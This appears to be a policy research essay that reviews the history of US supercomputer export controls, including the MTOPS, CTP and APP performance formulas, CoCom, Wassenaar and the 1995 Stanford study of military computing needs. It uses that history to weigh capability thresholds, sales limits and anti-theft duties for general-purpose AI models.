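# Supercomputer export controls as a precedent for security thresholds on general-purpose AI models

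## What was controlled, and what is a general-capability threshold?

Supercomputer export controls were US rules, from the Cold War to the mid-2000s, on which fast computers American companies could sell abroad. The government called these machines "high-performance computers" rather than the everyday "supercomputers". For much of that period, officials sorted them by a single figure, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a computer's design. A company had to ask the government before shipping a computer above the limit to certain countries.

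People who work on AI policy have proposed a similar threshold for AI models. A model above some level of capability would count as a strategic asset, and its developer would have to restrict who may have it, protect it from theft, or both. The long history of computer controls shows how a closely related idea worked in practice.

### Licences, dual use and foreign availability

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a buyer abroad. Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the President, and the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" goods through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), called the Bureau of Export Administration until 2002. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023) gives the current legal definition of dual-use goods as items that have civilian applications and also "military, terrorism,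 weapons of mass destruction, or law-enforcement-related applications". Computers easily fit this definition, and *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) lists weather forecasting, climate modelling and the simulation of nuclear tests as uses of the same class of machine.

Officials can control such goods by purpose or by performance, and one American regulation, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), does both. One entry applied missile controls to hybrid computers combined with software specially designed for modelling or designing complete rocket systems. To apply that entry, an official had to know what the product was for. The definition of a supercomputer covered "any computer" at or above 1,500 MTOPS, whether it was built for weather forecasting or warhead design.

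The 1,500 MTOPS line is a general-capability threshold, meaning a limit on how powerful a general-purpose technology can be, whatever its use, before special rules apply. Such a threshold is attractive because officials can check a specification much more easily than a buyer's intentions. Its drawback is that most of the buyers it affects are probably harmless. In practice, the United States never relied on computing performance alone. The same 1994 regulation set different thresholds for different destinations: 6 MTOPS for Iran and Syria, 500 for countries on a nuclear nonproliferation list, and 1,000 for a more trusted group.

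A licence requirement fails when the controlled destination can get a comparable product elsewhere in sufficient quantity, a condition called foreign availability. According to Casey, Congress had begun by 1969 to require the President to consider other sources of supply before controlling a good and, where such sources existed, to coordinate the control with allies.

People disagree about when that condition holds. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes a dispute over the American manufacturer Cray's 1990 request to sell India a supercomputer. The review dragged on, India built its own machine and marketed it against Cray's, and the deal collapsed in 1993. Exporters called it a horror story. Nonproliferation advocates answered that the delay had slowed Indian weapons work, and that India had built its own computer because it could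 not buy an equivalent one on the open market.

Some of them went further and held that foreign availability is irrelevant where a treaty forbids the United States from helping a weapons programme. That seems right for a sale to a known weapons laboratory, but it is much less persuasive for a general threshold, since most buyers above it have nothing to do with such a programme.

### CoCom, the agreement with Japan, and Wassenaar

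From 1949 the United States coordinated its controls with allies through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, whose members were most of NATO, Japan and, eventually, Australia. The members kept a common list of goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc, China and other communist states. They met in Paris, largely out of public view, and one member could block another's sale. Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that no treaty bound the members and that only the United States controlled re-exports, the resale of its goods from one foreign country to another.

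Enforcement was patchy. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg willingly supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machining equipment that CoCom's rules plainly forbade. Norway's trade ministry falsely listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's falsely registered them as older models that the controls didn't cover. Galeev and Sastry write that Soviet submarines became quieter as a result.

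Supercomputers came into this system fairly late. Cray brought out its first machines in the mid-1970s, and for some years the market was small enough to watch. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a period when there were only a few supercomputers, almost all American, with speeds in the low hundreds of MTOPS. The machines were also large and needed prolonged vendor support, which Johnston says made them difficult to acquire and use in secret.

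Japan learned to build supercomputers in the early 1980s. In 1984 the American and Japanese governments agreed to coordinate their sales to third countries, including non-communist ones that CoCom did not cover, and they modified the agreement in 1986, 1990 and 1994. By June 1991, according to Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, they had agreed to consult each other before every supercomputer export to a country of security or proliferation concern. The agreement also constrained American policy on supercomputers, which, Arquilla (1996) notes in *Between a Rock and a Hard-Drive*, could not change without Japan's assent.

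At first the American side of the arrangement relied on informal guidelines and on talks between manufacturers and an interagency group. The manufacturers lobbied for a precise definition, partly because they hoped it would limit the Defense Department's ability to delay their trade. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second (a floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part). The measure then changed to MTOPS, and the threshold became 195. McLoughlin and Fergusson date that definition to 1992, but Fitzwater was already using the figure in June 1991.

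The next change to the threshold involved a lot of bargaining. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced a new line of 2,000 MTOPS, but the regulation of February 1994 set it at 1,500. Johnston credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. McLoughlin and Fergusson say that Japan protested against a decision taken without it and would go no higher than 1,500. The text of the regulation supports their account. In it, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that it had agreed the level with its partner in the supercomputer regime and that the United States was still seeking 2,000, which would be odd if Washington had changed its own mind.

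After the Soviet bloc collapsed, CoCom's 17 members decided in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lists 33 founding members by July 1996 in its account of its origins, including Russia, which had been a main target of CoCom's controls. Members maintain common control lists and tell each other about certain sales and refusals, but each decides on its own licences. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* describes a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance. The new body had neither CoCom's veto nor any bar on "undercutting", which is selling a country something that another member has just refused to sell it. Foreign availability therefore became harder to prevent, because a fellow member could now lawfully be the other supplier.

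### The AI terms

Current AI models are made by training, a process in which software adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and is much easier to carry out of a building than a Cray supercomputer was.

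An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer may keep the training data and much else private, but it cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with the measures used for computers, which are speeds. A computer that runs at a trillion operations a second for ten days performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training compute is a total of this kind. The difference matters for enforcing a limit, because an inspector can calculate a computer's speed from its design but cannot determine a model's training compute from its weights alone.

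A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a drawing can count as a release. "Technology" in export control has traditionally meant the know-how for making a product, not the product itself. If a government controlled a model's weights this way, a developer might need a licence before giving some of its own engineers access to them.

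### What it means to call a model strategic

The American and Japanese governments called supercomputers a matter "of strategic concern" in 1991, and the reason they gave was the machines' value for developing nuclear weapons and missiles. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, think usefulness of that kind is insufficient. They propose a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

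Importance is the asset's military or economic value. An externality is a cost or benefit to the nation that the firms or military services handling the asset do not take into account, so they will not look after it properly on their own. Nationalization is the degree to which one country gains or loses relative to its rivals. Since the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any one of them is not strategic. Machine guns matter a great deal to an army, but most states can easily make or buy them, so there is no externality for the government to correct. Publications in basic science have large spillovers, but rivals benefit from them too.

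Supercomputers do qualify on this account, though the reason has little to do with warheads. Their makers learned from each generation how to build the next, and early sales led to libraries of software that newcomers lacked, so an early lead tended to last. Ding and Dafoe contrast this with steel, whose production methods had become standard and spread easily. They see AI differently from supercomputers, chiefly as something like electricity, a technology that benefits the whole economy and that private investors underfund because they cannot capture most of the gains. That reasoning supports helping AI spread at home much more than it supports withholding it from others, and they warn against choosing a policy just because a technology is labelled "strategic".

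They were writing about AI as a field, before the current generation of models, but the formula applies reasonably well to a single model. Importance would depend on what the model can do. The externality is easiest to see in theft. A developer whose weights are stolen suffers the commercial loss, but much of the damage to national security falls on other people, so the developer will probably spend less on protection than the country would want. Nationalization would depend on how much a rival gained from the stolen copy, which would not be very much if the rival could download an equally good open-weight model.

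The formula cannot provide a threshold, because its factors are continuous and have no units. Ding and Dafoe concede that the cut-offs are unclear in places, and they stress that an asset's strategic level depends on its surroundings and changes over time. Anyone setting a threshold still has to choose a measure and a number, and decide when to change them.

### Limits on sales and duties to guard

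A threshold does nothing until a government attaches a rule to it, and two kinds of rule are at issue for AI models.

A sales limit restricts whom the owner may supply. It applies when something changes hands, and officials ask about the buyer, the destination and the intended use. It fails when a seller ignores it, a buyer lies, or the goods move on to somebody else, as smuggled computers did throughout the Cold War. A security duty requires the holder to protect the thing against theft, so it applies every day, even to a company that never sells a copy. Officials ask about locks, networks and staff, and the duty fails when a thief gets in.

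The supercomputer rules were almost entirely limits on sales. The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* records that buyers in countries such as India, Israel and Pakistan had to obtain a licence and agree to a security plan against misuse. Arquilla describes the typical precautions, in which technicians employed by the manufacturer ran the machine in a separate, secured facility and the purchaser received only its outputs. These conditions of sale were meant to stop the buyer from misusing the machine, and they did not require Cray to protect the computers in its own factory.

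An AI company that runs a model on its own servers and sells access to it does something rather similar, since customers receive answers but never hold the weights. It can serve customers all over the world without exporting a copy, but someone could still steal the weights. A limit on selling weights would hardly affect that company's business, while a duty to secure them might be expensive. For the developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, a ban on supplying certain countries would in effect forbid publication, and a duty to keep the weights secret would have no purpose once they were public.

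The 1994 definition of a supercomputer was outdated within a decade. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the 1994 threshold. What does that history show about treating general-purpose AI models as strategic assets once they pass some level of capability? And do the reasons a numerical threshold stopped working as a limit on lawful sales apply equally when a threshold is used to decide who must protect a model file from theft?

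## How was a computer's power turned into one number?

To find out whether a sale needed a licence, an American manufacturer first had to rate the computer in MTOPS. The formula for this rating, called composite theoretical performance (CTP), applied from August 1991 until April 2006, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). The rating was "composite" because the manufacturer added up the performance of the machine's parts, and "theoretical" because the manufacturer calculated it without running a program.

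The method appears in a technical note at the end of *Category 4* (2001), the part of the U.S. Export Administration Regulations that covers computers. The first two of its three steps rate each piece of arithmetic hardware, and the third combines the ratings.

### Rating each part

The basic unit of the calculation was the "computing element", typically a single arithmetic unit inside a processor. One chip might contain several.

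The exporter began with the element's rate, R, in millions of operations per second. For an element that did floating-point arithmetic, R depended on the time, t, that it took to add or multiply, measured in microseconds:

R = 1/t(add) or 1/t(multiply), whichever is larger

For an element that handled only fixed-point numbers, which are mostly whole numbers, R was 1/(3 × t(add)), so a fixed-point addition counted a third as much as a floating-point addition that took the same time. Many processors are "pipelined": they start a new operation on every tick of their clock, although each operation takes several ticks to finish. For these, the exporter used the rate with the pipeline full. A pipelined element running at 1.6 gigahertz (1.6 billion ticks a second) had an R of 1,600.

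The exporter then corrected for word length, WL, the number of bits in each number the element worked on. Longer words allow more precise results. The corrected figure was the element's theoretical performance, TP:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

L is 1 at 64 bits, 2/3 at 32 bits, and 1/2 at 16 bits. Halving the length of the numbers from 64 to 32 bits thus lowered an operation's score by only a third. If an element could do twice as many 32-bit operations as 64-bit ones, it scored a third higher at 32 bits, and the exporter had to use the highest score.

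### Adding the parts together

The exporter listed the elements from fastest to slowest and added them up, with a discount on every element after the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Each coefficient, C, depended on how the elements were connected. If they shared a memory, C was 0.75 for all of them. If they had separate memories and communicated over data channels, C was 0.75 up to the 32nd element, 0.60 up to the 64th, 0.45 up to the 256th and 0.30 after that. Slow channels could reduce it further. If a local area network connected the machines, as in an ordinary office, the exporter did not add their power together.

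Intel's Itanium 2, a server processor of the mid-2000s, is one example. The version in the Bureau's guide ran at 1.6 gigahertz and had two floating-point units, each of which could multiply and add in the same clock cycle. The CTP rules counted a unit that did two different operations at once as two elements, so the chip had four elements, each with a TP of 1,600 at 64 bits.

One processor: 1,600 + (3 × 0.75 × 1,600) = 5,200 MTOPS

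A server with 32 of these processors and a shared memory had 128 elements.

32 processors: 1,600 + (127 × 0.75 × 1,600) = 154,000 MTOPS

The individual ratings of the 32 processors add up to 166,400 MTOPS, and the server's rating is only about 7% lower. The gap is small because each chip's rating already includes the discount on three of its four elements. Applying the 0.75 to whole chips rather than to individual elements is an easy mistake, and gives 126,100 MTOPS.

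These figures cover only 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. An official calculation would also have had to consider the chip's fixed-point units and other word lengths, and its result could not have been lower. For scale, the 2001 rules controlled digital computers above 6,500 MTOPS.

Now suppose the manufacturer gives each of the 32 processors its own memory and joins them with a fast network of its own design. The first processor counts in full, the next seven at 0.75, the next eight at 0.60 and the last sixteen at 0.45.

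5,200 × (1 + 7 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.60 + 16 × 0.45) = 94,900 MTOPS

If the same 32 processors sit in separate machines on an office network, each machine is rated 5,200 and the ratings are not added together. This made some sense because many scientific problems require processors to exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves them idle. But other problems divide into parts that hardly interact, and for those the 32 separate machines are nearly as useful as the server.

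### What the rating left out

CTP measured the most a computer could do if its arithmetic units never had to wait. Netlib's *Theoretical Peak Performance* describes peak figures of this kind as a limit that actual speed never exceeds. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, cautioned in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher rating meant greater raw performance but not necessarily better performance on a given application. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that a computer's actual speed depends on what it is doing, because some operations take longer than others and some can overlap.

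The CTP formula's largest omission was probably memory speed. A processor cannot add two numbers until it has fetched them, and the formula has no term for how long that takes. Suppose each fetch in some program takes eight times as long as the arithmetic, and the processor waits for it. The computer then runs at a ninth of its theoretical speed. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic doubles the MTOPS rating but makes the program only 6% faster. Doubling the speed of the memory instead makes the program 80% faster and does not change the rating.

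The formula accounted for connections between processors only crudely. For elements with separate memories, the exporter reduced the coefficient if the data channels carried less than 20 megabytes a second, but higher speeds made no difference. Officials evidently knew that fast connections mattered, because the same 2001 rules separately controlled equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes a second, over sixty times the formula's cutoff.

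When several processors take turns on a bus, the shared path between processors and memory, adding more of them helps less and less. The rules had a formula for this case, with a coefficient of 0.75 divided by the number of elements sharing the path. With eight elements, each one after the first would count for less than a tenth of its speed. But exporters could use that formula only if the ordinary calculation gave 194 MTOPS or less, just under the 195 that defined a supercomputer in the early 1990s. Above that level, every additional element with access to the shared memory counted at 0.75 of its speed, whether there were two elements or 128.

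CTP also depended on details of a chip's design that made no difference to its user. A chip that runs at 1 gigahertz and completes two additions per cycle is rated at 2,000 MTOPS if a single unit does both additions, but at 1,750 if two separate units do them, because the discount applies to one of the units. The Bureau acknowledges in its guide that the calculation sometimes required proprietary information about a computer's design, and that even then experts had trouble agreeing on the answer.

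More seriously, CTP ranked computers in the wrong order. Traditional supercomputers, such as Cray's, used vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Ordinary "scalar" processors work through the numbers one by one. Vector machines came closer to their theoretical speed on a wide range of scientific work, but CTP did not account for this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the formula therefore significantly overstated the performance of systems built from ordinary processors relative to vector supercomputers.

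The advisory committee that drafted the guide included representatives of the computer industry, which had an interest in lower ratings for ordinary servers. But government computer experts had already reached a similar conclusion. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that they and industry representatives agreed that MTOPS was no longer a valid way to decide which individual machines needed a licence, partly because it could not properly rate new processor designs.

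If a measure overstates every computer's power equally, officials can correct for it by raising the limit. Changing the limit can't fix a measure that ranks computers in the wrong order, because a limit low enough to catch the vector supercomputer will also catch many ordinary servers that are less useful for the work the government is worried about.

Even a much better formula would have been imprecise. According to the guide, better software can in some cases double an application's performance on the same hardware. Governments argued over much smaller differences. The United States and Japan, for instance, disagreed over 1,500 or 2,000 MTOPS, a gap of one third.

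### The replacement formula

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance, or APP, which the Wassenaar members had agreed on the previous December. The new formula is much shorter:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

Here R is the number of floating-point additions and multiplications, on numbers of 64 bits or more, that a processor can complete in a second. W is a weight, 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. According to the Bureau's guide, the 0.9 came from the share of peak speed observed on "applications of interest", so the weight partly reflects real performance, though only as an average for a whole class of machines.

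The Itanium 2 completes four such operations per cycle, which at 1.6 gigahertz makes 6.4 billion a second, or 0.0064 teraflops.

One processor: 0.3 × 0.0064 = 0.00192 WT

32 processors: 32 × 0.00192 = 0.0614 WT

The table compares the two formulas for the same chips. The CTP figures cover 64-bit floating-point arithmetic only, as before.

| Arrangement of Itanium 2 processors | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) |
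|---|---:|---:|
| One processor | 5,200 | 0.00192 |
| 32 with shared memory | 154,000 | 0.0614 |
| 32 with separate memories, on the maker's own fast network | 94,900 | 0.0614 |
| 32 single-processor machines on an office network | 5,200 each | 0.00192 each |

APP roughly corrected the ranking problem. A processor in the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, had a peak speed a little under three times that of the Itanium 2, but its APP was more than eight times as high. APP was also easier to calculate, because an exporter could usually find the clock speed and the number of operations per cycle in published sales literature and no longer had to decide how many elements a chip contained. The exceptions were machines built around chips whose circuits the user can reconfigure after purchase. For these, the exporter might still need the manufacturer's private information.

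APP kept other faults of the earlier formula. It is still a peak figure, and it ignores memory and the speed at which data enters and leaves the machine. It also kept the rule about networks, which produced some odd results. The Bureau interpreted both formulas to mean that exporters should add up processors joined by a manufacturer's proprietary network, but not those joined by industry-standard networks, even fast ones such as InfiniBand. One of the guide's examples is the SGI Altix 4700, which could have 10,240 Itanium 2 processors in 20 groups connected by standard networks. Its rating was that of a single group of 512 processors, 0.983 WT. A Cray XT3 with only 1,024 ordinary processors, joined by Cray's own network, was rated 1.597 WT. Buyers could exploit the same rule by linking many cheap computers, and this clustering became a problem for the whole control system.

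The new formula also had sharp cutoffs. A processor counted as a vector processor only if it had at least two vector units and eight vector registers (small, fast stores inside the chip) of at least 64 elements each. A design that narrowly missed this definition had its weight cut by two thirds. A chip that could not do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic had an APP of zero, however fast it was. This would matter later for AI chips, which do much of their work on shorter numbers.

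APP is a narrow measure of computing power, as the guide's entry for the Sun Fire T2000 shows. The server's chip had eight cores for whole-number work, but they shared one floating-point unit, so the server's APP was only 0.00011 WT, about a seventeenth of that of a single Itanium 2. It would have been nearly useless for simulating an explosion, as the rating implies, but the rating doesn't indicate how well it handled work that needs only whole numbers.

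### The case for an imperfect number

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide, an export rating has to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and a single number for each computer. The Bureau accepts that no simple measure like APP can predict performance on every application.

The obvious alternative is a benchmark, a standard program that the manufacturer runs and times. It would take account of memory and connections, and would often be a better guide to what the buyer could do. But any choice of program would favour some computer designs over others. The result would also depend on the software, so a computer that was under the limit when sold might exceed it a year later if a programmer found a faster way to run the benchmark.

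Exporters also have an incentive to get low benchmark results if they want to avoid a licence, even though companies want high results to show customers. It is very easy to make a computer run slowly, but a formula based on the hardware is much harder to cheat. Under both CTP and APP, if a manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure that its processors could operate simultaneously, the exporter had to assume that they did. The company would therefore have had to understate its machine to customers in order to understate it to the government.

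A company can also calculate a computer's rating before building it, and so can tell whether a planned product will need a licence. Because every manufacturer uses the same formula, identical hardware gets the same rating, and an official in Washington or Tokyo can check the arithmetic without having to trust the seller. The formula is still not neutral between designs, and makers of ordinary servers had good reason to complain about this under CTP.

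A peak figure also arguably suits export control better than it suits a customer. A customer wants to know what the machine will usually do, while an official deciding whether to let it go abroad may reasonably want to know the most it could do. The Bureau describes APP as a "not to exceed" value. For that purpose, leaving out memory and software is cautious, though it puts some harmless machines above the limit. The value is also a ceiling only for the computer as shipped. If the manufacturer could later unlock extra speed for a fee, the exporter left that speed out of the original APP rating and recalculated when the customer paid for the upgrade.

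## Why did the United States think raw computing power worth controlling?

Limiting computing speed is worthwhile only if something important depends on it. When the American and Japanese governments renegotiated their supercomputer agreement in 1991, they cited nuclear weapons and missiles. In March 1992 President Bush gave Congress further reasons: code-breaking, strategic defence and anti-submarine warfare. But *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) says the policy had run for many years without any rigorous study of which military uses it was meant to prevent, or whether it could prevent them.

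Their report, written at Stanford University for the Commerce and Defense Departments, was an attempt to fill that gap. They had about three months.

### Three premises and two bounds

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on computers make sense only if three premises all hold:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security cannot be solved without high-performance computers, or can be solved only very badly.
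2. Some countries of concern have the scientific and military means to work on such problems.
3. The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

There is no reason to control computers if either of the first two assumptions is false, and no way to control them if the third is false. For instance, a country that cannot build a modern fighter gains little from a computer that can design one. The authors also pointed out that the policy assumed speed was the most important property of a computer for this work, and that a single number such as CTP could measure it.

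Goodman and colleagues turned the premises into a threshold by estimating two bounds. The lower bound is the performance that governments can no longer control. It was the performance of either the best Western computer sold too widely to track or the best computer that countries of concern already had, whichever was faster. Goodman and colleagues assumed that officials could track a model for about two years after it went on sale, so they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995.

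Each use worth denying requires a minimum computer speed. The upper bound is the lowest of these minimums that is still above the lower bound.

Suppose the lower bound is 4,500 MTOPS, and three military projects need at least 1,000, 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. Export controls can't restrict the computing power needed for the first project. A limit between 4,500 and 7,000 restricts what the other two need, while a limit of 8,000 leaves the 7,000 project unrestricted for no security benefit. If ordinary computers improve until the lower bound is 7,500, controls can no longer restrict the 7,000 project, wherever the limit is set.

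The lower bound rises as ordinary computers get faster, and the minimum computing power needed for any given problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods. Every use therefore eventually needs less computing power than the controls can restrict, so the policy can last only as long as new, more demanding uses keep appearing.

### The computer used and the computer needed

Most of the evidence on military uses came from databases that a Defense Department office had compiled on about 700 applications. The databases mainly recorded which computers each project's team was using and what the team expected to want next. This was a poor guide to the minimum computing power a project needed, because a team with a fast computer will use all of its power, either to finish sooner or to add detail.

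To find the minimum, Goodman and colleagues had to ask engineers for the least computing power that could run their programs. The engineers were not used to the question, since most felt their current computer was barely adequate, and Goodman and colleagues admit that the answers were rather subjective. They also had time to interview people from only a small fraction of the projects. The table gives some cases where they reported both figures.

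| Project | Computer used or planned (MTOPS) | Estimated minimum (MTOPS) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Design of the F-22 fighter | 958 | about 189 |
| Design of a candidate joint strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Shipboard infrared detection of cruise missiles | about 13,000 | about 7,400 |
| Modelling the sea bed for shallow-water sonar | 21,125 (typical of sonar research) | 8,000–9,600 |

A list of the computers in use would therefore have made the case for controls look considerably stronger than it was. The minimums are also biased, because they come from American engineers. Scientists with worse hardware are often said to write more efficient programs, and where that is true, the real minimum abroad would be lower.

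### Nuclear weapons

Simulations let weapon designers try many variations of a design without exploding any of them. Designers build the simulation programs partly from measurements taken in real nuclear tests, so a country without such measurements cannot get reliable answers just by buying a faster machine. In 1995, no computer could simulate a weapon from basic physics alone.

The first American nuclear weapons were designed with mechanical calculators, and a personal computer is more than enough to repeat the work. Goodman and colleagues write that the common belief that nuclear weapons require enormous computing power "is not and never was true", citing a 1990 technical report by Jack Worlton on "myths" about high-performance computers and weapon design. They estimated that second-generation and later weapons would require at least 1,500 MTOPS as well as nuclear tests. They thought that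 probably no computer then available would be sufficient without the test data.

A select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, was much more worried. In 1999 it judged that China had been using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. China had agreed to stop nuclear testing, so it would have to rely more on simulation. The committee also believed that China had stolen American warhead designs, and that computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help China use those designs without new tests.

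The two sides partly agreed. The Cox Committee accepted that designing a warhead did not require a high-performance computer, and Goodman and colleagues accepted that controls could slow a country that already had nuclear weapons in improving them and checking that old ones still worked. They still disagreed about how much a computer in the low thousands of MTOPS would help. The committee estimated that complete three-dimensional simulation required a million MTOPS or more, about a hundred times the speed of the fastest computer the United States had exported to China, and conceded that the value of the slower machines was unclear. It also had little information on how China was using particular computers. Its published argument is mostly an inference from what China wanted and had bought, which makes weapons use plausible but doesn't establish how much difference the computers made.

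The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, finished its own study in June 1998. According to GAO's summary, the department expected faster computers to help China most, particularly if all nuclear testing stopped. India and Pakistan could now make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because both had collected data from their tests that May. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much, and a country just starting a nuclear weapons programme could manage with personal computers.

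Computing power therefore seems to matter most to countries that have enough test data to build a useful simulation but still need one. This was a problem for the policy because the range given for India and Pakistan was below what Goodman and colleagues had considered controllable three years earlier.

### Code-breaking

The most demanding code-breaking task that Goodman and colleagues discuss is the "brute force" attack, in which a computer tries possible keys until one unlocks the message. The message may be worthless by the time the key is found, so the minimum computing power depends on how soon the key is needed, for example within 24 hours.

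But the search for a key is very easy to divide. A thousand office computers can each try a thousandth of the keys without exchanging results. Exporters did not add up the ratings of machines on an office network, so none of these computers would have needed a licence.

Goodman and colleagues concluded that code-breaking could no longer justify controls or help set a threshold. A country with modest aims, such as reading one foreign government's messages in one cipher, could do a lot with commercially available equipment. It would still need the intercepted messages and people who understood the cipher, but limits on computers don't restrict access to either.

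### Aircraft and submarines

Designers of stealth aircraft use computers to calculate how radar waves scatter off the aircraft's surface and how air flows around it. This is difficult because a shape that is good for avoiding radar may be bad for flight, and vice versa. Even so, scientists at Lockheed, which built the F-117A stealth aircraft, estimated that a minicomputer of 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough for their needs. Goodman and colleagues thought that advanced composite materials were a much greater obstacle for other countries than computing power.

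The F-22 was harder to design because it had to be agile as well as difficult to detect, and its designers used a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. According to Goodman and colleagues, an IBM mainframe of 189 MTOPS could probably have done the work, but the Cray was more economical because long waits for results leave expensive engineers idle. But they also say that such an aircraft could not be designed without high-performance computing, because lesser machines could not run the detailed three-dimensional simulations at all. Perhaps they counted the mainframe as high-performance. Both computers were well below the 1,500 MTOPS that defined a supercomputer in 1995.

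The case for controls is stronger for submarines. One American project used a Cray rated at 21,125 MTOPS to simulate how sound travels through a submarine's structure and the surrounding water. Each run took 10 to 20 hours, and the engineers needed at least 2,000 runs, or about two to five years of continuous computing. A computer at the 1995 lower bound had about a fifth of the Cray's rating. If its real speed was in proportion, the same work would have taken roughly 11 to 23 years.

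Linking many small computers would not have helped much, because the program was hard to divide. A related problem, modeling the turbulent flow of water around a submarine, needed about a gigabyte of memory. That was a lot in 1995, and CTP did not measure memory.

To build a quieter submarine, a country would need not only computing power but also advanced materials and computer-controlled machine tools like those that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had supplied to the Soviet Union.

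Equipment may also need far less computing power to operate than to develop. One project to detect submarines by means other than sound used computers of about 2,000 to 4,600 MTOPS for development, but its engineers expected the finished sensor to need only about 500 MTOPS. A performance limit might therefore keep a country from developing such a sensor but not from operating one.

### Battlefield systems

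Weapon designers with a slower computer can usually wait longer for an answer, but on the battlefield a late answer may be useless. The shipboard infrared system in the table was intended to spot missiles such as the Russian "Sunburn", which flies fast and just above the water. The system's computer would have to recognise such a missile quickly enough for the crew to respond.

The computer also has to fit in a ship or aircraft and run on the power available there, so a room full of linked office machines cannot replace it. The F-22 was to carry a pair of computers rated at about 9,000 MTOPS, more than nine times as fast as the one its designers had used.

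Military weather forecasts also had to be ready by a deadline. A workstation of 200 MTOPS could run a global forecast at a resolution of 120 kilometres, but forecasts at 45 kilometres, which commanders wanted for planning operations, needed more than 10,000 MTOPS. Forecasting was also hard to split across networked computers. Goodman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran a weather model on 16 linked workstations. The workstations had a combined rating of about 640 MTOPS, but they ran the model at a quarter of the speed of a single Cray processor rated at 500. The researchers estimated that even with a network a hundred times faster, the workstations would have reached only half the Cray's speed.

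Command and communications need much less computing. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, most of the American military communications network ran on workstations of about 21 and 53 MTOPS. The network was inadequate in late 1990 but was working well by the start of the ground attack in February. The hardware had not changed, and the improvement came entirely from better software. Computers used for battle management in the mid-1990s were typically rated at 100 to 1,000 MTOPS. Goodman and colleagues thought military doctrine mattered at least as much as the equipment.

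They nevertheless reported that nearly all the battlefield applications they examined required 7,000 MTOPS or more, though many of these were systems still in development. They also wrote that few existing systems needed very fast computers. The military case for a high threshold thus depended quite heavily on American plans for future equipment.

### Where the limit could go

Goodman and colleagues found a group of research and design projects that needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of battlefield applications that needed at least about 10,000. The lower bound was 4,000 to 5,000, which left room for a threshold. They thought that raising the threshold from 4,000 to 7,000 would give up control of very few additional uses. Above 7,000, they saw little reason to release computers that could help with sonar development, radar imaging and defence against cruise missiles.

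They did not expect the room to last. They predicted that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997, above the start of the first group. More than two-thirds of the research and design applications for which they had data could already run on computers that nobody could control.

Given this result, an official who cares most about the remaining third, which included some of the submarine work, could still reasonably keep the controls. But the result doesn't support telling Congress that the controls protect nuclear weapons design and code-breaking in general, which is roughly how officials had justified them.

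### Who could have used the computers?

The Stanford evidence on military uses was almost entirely American. The government had also asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with the computers, and GAO criticised the study for omitting this and for its weak evidence on which computers were uncontrollable. Goodman, the principal author, explained that the government did not systematically collect information on foreign military computing.

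The criticism is slightly too harsh. The 1995 study does include a general comparison of several countries' abilities, and it argues that a proper judgement was a job for policymakers and intelligence agencies. Russia's expertise, at least, was hardly in question. One of Goodman's co-authors in *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

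The government also had not fully assessed how other countries might use the computers to develop weapons. A former Pentagon official told GAO that the Defense Department had made no threat assessment because nobody had asked it to. By September 1998 the Energy Department had covered nuclear weapons, but GAO found that officials had no information on how particular countries would use the computers to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons. The Defense Department objected that it had "considered" the risks in 1995, but GAO replied that the department had produced no documents to show how.

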